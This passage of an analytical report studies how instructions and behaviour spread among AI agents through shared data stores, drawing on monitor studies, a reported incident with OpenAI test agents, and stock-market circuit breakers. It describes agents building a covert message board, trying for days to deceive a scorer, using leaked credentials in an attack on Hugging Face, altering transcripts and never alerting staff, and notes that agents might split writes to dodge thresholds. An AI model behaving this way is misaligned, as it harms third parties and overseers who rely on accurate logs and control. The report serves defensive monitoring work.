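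In teams whose agents had different roles, the monitor identified attackers with over 80 per cent accuracy. If accuracy means the share of agents labelled correctly, a monitor that never flagged an agent would score 87.5 per cent in a team of eight with one attacker. Operators also need to know how many harmless agents the monitor cuts off, especially since one may be a supervisor that the whole team relies on, but the main results don't include a separate false-alarm rate.

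Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor acts only after some agents have been compromised. Removing a link prevents further spread from that agent but doesn't clean the agents that have already read the text. In the infection equation, this lowers β and leaves γ alone. If the monitor cuts off a share d of the carriers, β falls to (1 − d)β, and the spread dies out only if

d ≥ 1 − 2γ/β

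With β at 0.6 and γ at 0.1, the monitor has to catch at least two of every three carriers. If γ is zero, as it was for the OpenClaw agents when they had no outside help, the monitor has to catch all of them. A graph monitor therefore works much better when paired with something that restores infected files, such as a sandbox or a rollback.

### What outsiders can see on an open platform

In a small test, the researchers know every agent and record every message. Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for public infrastructure where agents operate without a central governing authority. They expect several bodies to govern these environments at once, if anyone governs them at all. Nobody in such a setting necessarily has the complete graph that a monitor like G-Safeguard needs.

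Most of the missing links are cases where one agent read another's post. Riegler and Gautam drew a link whenever one account commented on another's post, but their sample contained only 363 commenting accounts, compared with 8,827 that posted. An agent that reads a post and obeys it without commenting leaves no such link. Zenity could detect the visits to its page only because it owned the server. Moltbook's operators could in principle log which agent fetched which post, but they would not see what the agent saved in its files or sent through other channels, such as the more than 50 messaging services that OpenClaw connects to.

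The simulations' contact patterns don't carry over well either. Gu and colleagues paired agents at random, whereas attention on Moltbook was extremely uneven. A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that replies were rarely mutual, with a reciprocity of 4.1 per cent. A single average for β would hide the difference between a post that almost nobody reads and one that thousands of agents fetch every half hour.

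The condition for the spread to die out still helps in choosing a defence, because it identifies the two rates that a defence can change. I would trust it much less to forecast how many agents an instruction would reach. Because attention is uneven, a platform that can't check every message could still reduce the spread by checking the few dozen posts at the top of its most popular pages before agents fetch them again. This would miss private messages and add-ons, and add-ons were the most effective route in the OpenClaw tests.

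## The message board OpenAI's agents built in a package repository

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with each agent in its own sandbox and no direct internet access. About 1,200 of these agents found one another through a repository of software packages and built a message board in it, unlike the agents on Moltbook, which had joined an existing discussion site. By July 13, the OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

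Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. One was OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its response. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their text.

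The investigators' message counts are more reliable than their account of the agents' motives. They matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, so the transcripts seem nearly complete. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

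### How a package cache became a shared source

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a repository inside its research network that kept copies of what they requested. Every sandbox used the same Artifactory, so an agent could see what others had fetched. The permissions for installing packages also let agents create folders.

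One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded after hours of work that the flaw it was working on could never yield the flag. It had also noticed traces of other agents in the cache. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents looking through the cache read the name and replied by creating their own folders. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

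An earlier board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and add their own. On July 6, after a security incident, OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It resumed the tests on July 7, and within a day agents were writing to each other again, first on a smaller board and then on PHASEONE10841's.

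The fresh copy was a rollback. OpenAI could empty the cache in a day, but like the price reset on Amazon, this didn't remove the cause, part of which was in the model. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, during a period when the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases. This is a slower feedback loop than the one on the board. Some agents' behaviour earns a reward, the reward changes the model, and every later agent starts with the changed model.

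### What drew agents in

OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, presumably because they had more time to exhaust legitimate approaches.

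The agents had different tasks, but they soon had a problem in common. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. However, they concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Over the next few days, they worked mostly on finding a way to deceive this scorer.

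OpenAI had not switched on any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Like the contact list in the AI Village, the scorer's check did not exist, yet a whole group of agents worked on it for days. The belief in the check would have been harder to debunk than the list, because it came from a real outside source, which described the benchmark but not OpenAI's version of it. The agents also couldn't learn from experience, since submitting an answer ended an agent's run before it could tell the others the result.

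The board became more useful with every post because agents pooled their findings there. On the morning of July 9, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget arrived and called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets stand for a detail that OpenAI removed). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. PHASEONE[big] then began dividing up the work and sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others.

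Some assignments were experiments that agents ran on themselves to learn how the tests worked, and these could end the agents' runs. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen their flag and so expected to fail. One recruiter told such an agent that it had nothing to lose and that its experiment "saves hundreds". The false belief about the scorer therefore also made agents easier to recruit.

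The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents hoped that data stored there would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
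| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, three-quarters of the agents joined without an assignment, because what they read on the board seemed useful. In that case, most of the recruitment would have continued even if a defence had removed the coordinators.

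Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

### What the growth curve measures

From one agent to 1,200 in five days looks like an epidemic. The rate at which agents joined tells a less simple story.

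| Time since the first message | Agents joining | Average per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 3 hours | 53 | 18 |
| Next 3 hours | 23 | 8 |
| Next 115 hours, to the end of July 13 | about 1,120 | about 10 |

(The first two rows count agents that posted, while the last may include some that only read.)

The rate at which new agents joined fell by more than half in the second three hours, although OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the reproduction number had stayed above 1, the rate should have kept rising until few agents were left to reach. Only agents that searched the cache could find the board, and most agents may never have had a reason to search it.

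Later growth came in jumps because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11. Suppose 40 of 4,000 running agents join the board in one hour, and 80 of 8,000 join an hour later, after a new batch has started. The number of newcomers has doubled, but each agent's chance of joining is still 1 per cent. To measure contagion, a monitor would have to divide the number of newcomers by the number of running agents that had not yet joined, and check whether this share rises as the board gets busier. Outsiders can't do this calculation because OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents.

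Even a rising share could have another cause, because copies of one model with similar tasks tend to have the same ideas at about the same stage of their work. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other. Wijk and colleagues could tell that one later mailbox was copied rather than independently invented only because the transcript showed its creator inspecting another agent's mailbox first.

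The attack itself provides better evidence of contagion. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90 per cent joined in, so the arrival of new batches can't explain their change of behaviour. An agent first got data out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and another agent reproduced the result and posted it. Participation was climbing rapidly by 06:00, and joining peaked between 08:00 and 09:00. Hundreds of agents could read the same post, so this was closer to a broadcast than to infection from one agent to the next. Over the whole period, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined, a lower share partly because some agents' runs had ended before the attack started.

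The fall in activity is just as hard to interpret. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. All 11 agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. On July 13, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The fall is therefore not evidence that the agents lost interest or that a safeguard at OpenAI worked.

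The messages outlasted the agents that wrote them. After July 13, a new wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted conventions from the first wave. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to regain administrator rights over Artifactory.

### The agents' own HOLD, VETO and STOP

As more agents shared files and tools, they developed rules for stopping one another. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposed action, and STOP to call off work in progress. Some shared items had an owner, and only that agent was supposed to change them. Wijk and colleagues counted 3,810 coordination messages by July 13, about 6 per cent of the board's text messages. This category also includes plans, assignments and permissions to go ahead.

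Some of these rules worked. On July 9, an agent volunteered to test a risky way of restarting its environment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others had posted warnings not to repeat the test, and agents became much more careful about similar tests. In another case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate and took over the file again.

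In other cases the rules failed. One agent proposed a higher-stakes action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. A third, which had obtained outside credentials, noted that there were no HOLDs on them and took this as permission to explore what they could open. The first and third cases had the same weakness as the successful countdown, because the agents treated silence as consent.

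The rules also did little to protect outsiders. In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent called 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But an agent with the same name had found Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use, so the veto limited only one method in an attack that 38148c was helping to carry out.

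On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures gave agents a way to check who wrote a message, a part of provenance that the store had lacked. But a signature doesn't show that an order is sensible, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

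An operator should not rely on such rules to make agents stop themselves, but could use them as a warning sign. Folder names in a package repository don't normally contain words like "veto", so even a simple search for these words would have found something odd.

### Signals that people saw and rules that might have tripped

OpenAI received several warnings before and during the incident. The last column of this table is reasoning from hindsight about three rules that OpenAI could have set in advance. The rules would respond to writes unrelated to installing packages, the number of new writers per hour, and many agents reading one unfamiliar path.

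| Date | What people or tools noticed | What followed | Would a rule have tripped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI reports no response | Unrelated writes: yes, two weeks earlier. The others: uncertain |
| June 27 | A tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Unrelated writes: yes. The others: perhaps, but people had already found the board |
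| July 4–6 | Heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found that agents had administrator rights | OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and resumed tests on July 7 | Unrelated writes: yes. The others: probably, if software could tell the agents apart |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI reports no alert of its own | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 | All three: probably within hours |
| July 19–20 | A tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19 | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 and linked them to Hugging Face the next day | All three: yes, but far too late |

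The rule about unrelated writes would have tripped first, because a single note was enough to trigger it. It could also have produced many false alarms, since a request for an outside page could leave an entry in the cache too. The rule would have needed a list of what a package installation normally writes. If it had learned this from recent traffic in July, it would have accepted misuse as normal. Besides the messages, the part of the cache that held the main board contained about 18.8 million entries, and Wijk and colleagues estimate from a sample that less than 5 per cent of these looked like ordinary use.

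Counting new writers would have worked well on July 8, when an average of 18 agents an hour joined in the first three hours. A threshold of ten would almost certainly have tripped by 02:00 the next morning. In May and June, however, many agents used the same Artifactory credential, so a count by account could have counted dozens of writers as one. The rule requires each run to have an identity that agents cannot share or change.

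Counting writes instead of writers would avoid that problem, but file transfers would inflate the count. Agents could send a file only by splitting it into pieces, about 190 on average, and these pieces made up 87 per cent of the board's entries. One agent sending a large file could therefore produce more writes than 50 agents starting a conversation.

The rule about reading would need to exclude popular packages, which many agents fetch for good reasons. That exclusion wouldn't apply to the board's top-level list, which agents had to read to find new messages. The list had grown to 14 megabytes by the evening of July 9. The published figures for May and June don't show how many agents read the notes, so it is unclear whether this rule would have helped then.

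Better detection would have made little difference on June 27, because responders already knew about the board but had no rule for what to do next. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. The test continued, and agents kept their access until the outage about a week later. Detection also changed little in Xie and colleagues' experiments until something acted on it.

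A rule could have required OpenAI to stop the test as soon as anyone found agents from separate runs communicating, and to restart it only after a named person approved. Stopping alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI took Artifactory offline on July 5 and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and a new board still appeared within a day of the restart. A restart should also have required a trial with a few agents, to see whether they still left each other notes.

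*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its data was affected. OpenAI found its connection to the attack on July 20. That day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs. OpenAI reported that all workloads on the research model's family had been shut down by July 23, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29.

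### What OpenAI changed

By the time of its August report, OpenAI had removed Artifactory from the environment where agents run. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and bars that code from reaching the internet directly or through another service. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents still share.

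These measures address the shared source. Making a store read-only would stop agents from creating folders, but it might not prevent all contact. Agents first noticed each other through the traces of ordinary downloads, and if one agent can see what another requests, the other can send a message through its choice of request. A safer store would show each agent only its own activity.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model uses tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is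 also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on escalation rules specifically for unauthorised coordination between agents.

The two half-hours might have been short enough on July 11, since about 80 minutes passed between the first data from Hugging Face and the rapid climb in participation. But responders would also have needed a fast way to stop the runs. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop them. OpenAI says it is building tools that can find and halt tests by type of workload, agent or task.

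OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have come by early on July 10, within about 30 hours of PHASEONE10841's first message. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI already knew the outcome when it made the claim. It doesn't say how many false alarms the monitors raise, which will determine whether staff keep pausing tests when they are unsure.

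The monitors also need accurate records that agents cannot write to. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though OpenAI reports that this did not affect the logs its own monitors read.

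## Trading algorithms and stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges have had rules for market-wide trading halts since 1988, so stock markets provide the longest record of automatic halts on programs that read and write a shared data source. The programs share the order book, which lists unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices. When one program adds or cancels an order, it changes what every other program reads next.

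These programs followed numerical rules set by their owners and were not language models. Exchanges recorded every trade, so researchers can reconstruct the programs' failures in great detail.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes. They recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and the SEC), traces the sudden fall to one large order in a thin market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index.

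The European debt crisis had worried traders all day, and offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

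Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means many buyers. But much of the volume that day came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little. They bought some of the fund's contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. The resales raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

A simplified model shows how this loop can amplify trading volume. Suppose the market trades V contracts in one minute and the program sells 0.09 × V in the next. If each contract sold changes hands k times before it reaches a lasting buyer, the program's sales create 0.09 × k × V of new volume. The loop gain is 0.09 × k, which exceeds 1 once k is above 11. The regulators did not estimate k, and other orders also contributed to the volume. A program that accounted for price could have slowed its selling as the price fell.

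| Time in New York | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |

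The pause came from a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that it trips when waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. For the next five seconds, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, told the Senate banking committee that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause.

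CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return and urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. CME had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know whether the low price would have attracted buyers anyway. But the fund's program provides some evidence of what had changed, because prices rose even though it sold more than twice as fast after the pause as before it. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so in its last six minutes. The exchange had not found or stopped the program that started the trouble, and didn't need to, because buyers had returned.

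### Many trades and almost no change

In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, or roughly 135 contracts traded for each one added. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The same ratio of total activity to net change could be a signal for other shared sources. For example, if agents make 500 edits to a file in an hour and only four lines end up different, they are probably undoing each other's work.

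The ratio alone would be a poor alarm, though. Kirilenko and colleagues compared May 6 with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. They always traded a lot and held little, so the ratio would have been high on calm days too. It can also be infinite after just two trades that cancel out.

The trading on May 6 was dangerous because offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. A monitor therefore needs a minimum level of activity and a second measure, such as the offers remaining in a market or the number of tasks agents have finished. Trading volume can't serve as the second measure because it was high throughout the crash.

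### When every firm had its own breaker

As the E-mini recovered, a second crisis began in individual stocks. Many trading firms' programs paused automatically when prices moved too far. During these pauses, staff checked for faulty data, added up their losses and considered whether exchanges might cancel some trades. The pauses protected individual firms but together removed many of the buyers the market relied on.

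Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post to meet their duty to quote a price when they don't want to trade. Shares in some companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 prices. Exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed, which they could do only because they had complete records.

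The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had also slowed trading in several stocks, but this did little because brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges, where prices kept falling. Shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, fell to one cent about two minutes after the NYSE's rule tripped, according to CME Group's account of the incident.

The rule that would have halted trading on every exchange did not trip because it required a fall of 10 per cent, and the market had fallen by about 9.

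### The present US rules

That rule had changed several times. The SEC recounts the changes in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), its order making the current version permanent.

| Year | Falls that halted trading | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19% | The crash of October 1987 |
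| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | Share prices had risen so much that the old thresholds had become falls of about 4.5% and 7% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Both halts had tripped in October 1997, at falls the industry considered too small |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 | The Flash Crash had not reached 10% |

The first two versions of the stock-market circuit breakers went out of date because their thresholds were set in points instead of percentages. An operator who halts agents when their combined traffic reaches 200 messages a minute will have the same problem once the number of agents doubles.

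Under the current rule, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

Individual stocks have separate rules. The first version, introduced after the Flash Crash, paused a stock when its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as Kiplinger reported in *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Price bands later replaced it. They work as follows for a large company's stock during most of the day:

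1. Software averages the stock's price over the past five minutes.
2. It sets a band 5 per cent above and below that average. If the average is $40, the band runs from $38 to $42.
3. Exchanges refuse trades outside the band.
4. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's home exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction.

The bands move with the average price, so they limit how quickly a price falls but not how far. They also prevent trades at a penny, which is better than cancelling them in the evening.

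### August 2015 and March 2020

The first severe test of the bands came on August 24, 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). The S&P 500 fell by less than 6 per cent at its lowest point, so the market-wide halt did not trigger.

Most of the pauses were in funds. A trading firm works out what a fund is worth from the prices of the stocks it holds. When many of those stocks had paused or not yet opened, firms' programs couldn't price the funds reliably, and firms offered to buy fewer shares of them. Some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings and hit their own bands, so pauses in stocks had helped cause pauses in funds.

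The 2012 market-wide circuit-breaker rule first halted trading in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. A group of exchanges and trading firms reconstructed that month's four halts for the SEC in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of the halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 9 | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
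| March 12 | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts worked well. Software computed the S&P 500 index every second and sent a message when it had fallen by 7 per cent. Exchanges then stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. All the stocks in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

However, CME didn't receive the automatic message, so its staff joined a conference call and halted futures by hand about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges also let through about 5,000 trades, which they later cancelled.

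It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The Working Group concluded that they did, because prices moved less from second to second afterwards. The SEC found this evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually become steadier after the opening anyway. The SEC did accept that the halts appeared to do no harm.

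The bands also triggered many pauses. More than 28 per cent of stocks listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq had at least one that month, compared with 1.4 per cent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

The pandemic was real news that justified lower prices. A rule based only on the size of a fall responds the same way whether such news or a runaway feedback loop caused it.

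### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent ended it for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day, and again on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

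The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do so immediately. In the US, the gap is six points and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

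### The magnet effect

The rush to trade before the market reaches a known threshold is called the magnet effect. Suppose an investor must raise cash by the afternoon. If a halt seems unlikely, she can wait for a better price, but as the index approaches the threshold, she sells in case she can't later. Her sale brings the index closer to the threshold and gives the next investor more reason to sell, so the breaker itself creates a feedback loop.

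Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the same market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile near the threshold and trading increased sharply. Their market data supported these predictions. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that having a breaker made the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it.

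Some of the evidence for the magnet effect comes from China. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of these ceilings was six times as strong once the index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide threshold. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) also reports support for the effect, because more sell orders accumulated the longer a stock remained hard to trade. This evidence is weaker, since sell orders would accumulate at any price limit in a crash, whether or not the limit had attracted sellers.

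The US evidence is mixed on whether a circuit breaker's threshold speeds up a fall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls of March 2020 seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. But a fall that reaches 7 per cent within minutes of the opening has to be fast, so acceleration alone doesn't show that the threshold caused it. WFE, the exchanges' industry group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

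The Working Group relied on what happened after trading resumed. The index fell past 7 per cent on all four days, and on March 16 it came within one percentage point of the 13 per cent threshold. On March 11 it fell by just over 6 per cent and did not trigger the first halt. If thresholds pulled prices strongly, these near misses would be surprising. But a magnet effect only makes a halt more likely, and five days are far too few to measure a change in that likelihood.

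The evidence suggests that the danger depends on what traders lose by waiting. A 15-minute halt costs most of them little, but being unable to sell until the next day can be very expensive. In the US, trading ends for the day if the market falls 20 per cent. This halt has never been triggered, so nobody knows how traders would behave as the market neared that threshold.

One possible remedy is to make the trigger harder to anticipate. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that a halt based on volatility, instead of a fixed price, weakens the magnet effect. AI agents that know about a limit could also act in anticipation of it. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to evade a check that wasn't switched on. If agents learned that a breaker would trip at 100 writes an hour, they might hurry to write before it tripped or divide their writes among several accounts.

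### Estimating the reproduction number from times alone

Calculating the reproduction number m directly requires a record of which action triggered which, which most shared sources lack. A Hawkes process, a statistical model that seismologists also use for aftershocks, can estimate m from the times of events alone. It assumes that every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

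Here λ(t) is the expected number of events per minute at time t, given everything that has happened so far. The background rate μ covers events with outside causes, such as news. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ, and φ(s) is the extra rate that an event still adds s minutes later. Adding up this extra rate over all future times gives the mean number of events that one event directly triggers:

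m = ∫ φ(s) ds, from s = 0 to infinity

A common choice is φ(s) = (m/τ) × e^(−s/τ), in which the effect fades over a typical time τ. With m = 0.8 and τ = 1 minute, an event raises the expected rate by 0.8 events per minute at first and by 0.29 a minute later. If outside causes produce two events per minute, each of those events starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 events, including itself. The total is therefore ten events per minute on average, eight of which are reactions to earlier ones.

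In practice, the observer knows only the event times and has to find μ, m and τ. A computer tries many values and keeps those that maximise

Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

over the period of observation. The first term is large if the model gives a high rate at the moments when events occurred. The second term prevents the computer from simply choosing a high rate everywhere.

*Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) applied this method to changes in the E-mini's price and found that m had risen from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 on. By the formula for chain length, the average chain had grown from 1.4 price changes to at least 3.3. The increase looked like a consequence of automated trading and a possible warning of crashes.

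Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) disputed this in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*. Filimonov and Sornette had used short time windows and assumed that the effect of each price change faded quickly, so they could have missed slow reactions. Suppose each price change triggers 0.6 others within ten minutes and another 0.35 over the following days. In a ten-minute window, the slow reactions look like outside events, and the estimate of m comes out near 0.6 instead of 0.95. When Hardiman and colleagues allowed reactions to fade slowly over days, they found that m stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. In their view, automation had made reactions faster but had not increased their number.

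Filimonov and Sornette replied that long windows produce the opposite error, an estimate of m that is too high. If the background rate changes during the window, the fitted model can wrongly attribute busy periods to chains of reactions. They showed that fitting a Hawkes process to independent events whose rate shifted could give an m near 1, although the true value was 0.

A shortcut that Hardiman and Bouchaud published in 2014 makes this error easy to see. It uses only the number of events in each of many equal windows. If the background rate is constant and the windows are long enough to contain whole chains, the variance of these counts divided by their mean is 1/(1 − m)². Rearranging gives

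m = 1 − √(mean/variance)

Suppose agents write to a file independently of each other, so the true m is 0. They average 10 writes an hour at night and 30 during the day, and nights and days are equally long.

| Hours included | Mean number of writes | Variance | Estimated m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Day only | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Night and day together | 20 | 120 | 0.59 |

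The variance in the last row is the sum of the ordinary variation within each period (20) and the variation between periods (100). A daily work schedule produces an apparent reproduction number of 0.59.

Both sides identified real errors, and no window length avoids both errors. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) likewise lists news shocks and calendar patterns among the things that can make markets volatile without feedback. Filimonov and Sornette's objection to long windows is especially serious for AI agents, because operators start them in batches. OpenAI's launches on July 10 and 11 would probably have raised an estimate of m even if no agent had influenced another. Short windows would also be risky, since an agent may react to a note a week after another agent wrote it.

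An estimate of m is therefore more useful for comparing similar periods than for deciding whether m has crossed 1. Operators of agents can also run experiments, which observers of a market usually can't. They could add harmless notes at random times and count how many extra actions follow. Because the timing is random, daily schedules and new batches would not systematically distort the result.

### One price, one clock and one operator

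The most useful idea from markets is to halt the shared system instead of the programs that use it. CME could stop executing orders without reaching the fund's program or understanding its rules. In the same way, the owner of a shared data store can refuse all writes without any agent's cooperation. The halt has to cover every store that agents could use instead, or they may move elsewhere, as the orders for Accenture did. The auction is also worth copying. Agents could submit proposed actions during a halt, and the operator could review them together before carrying any out.

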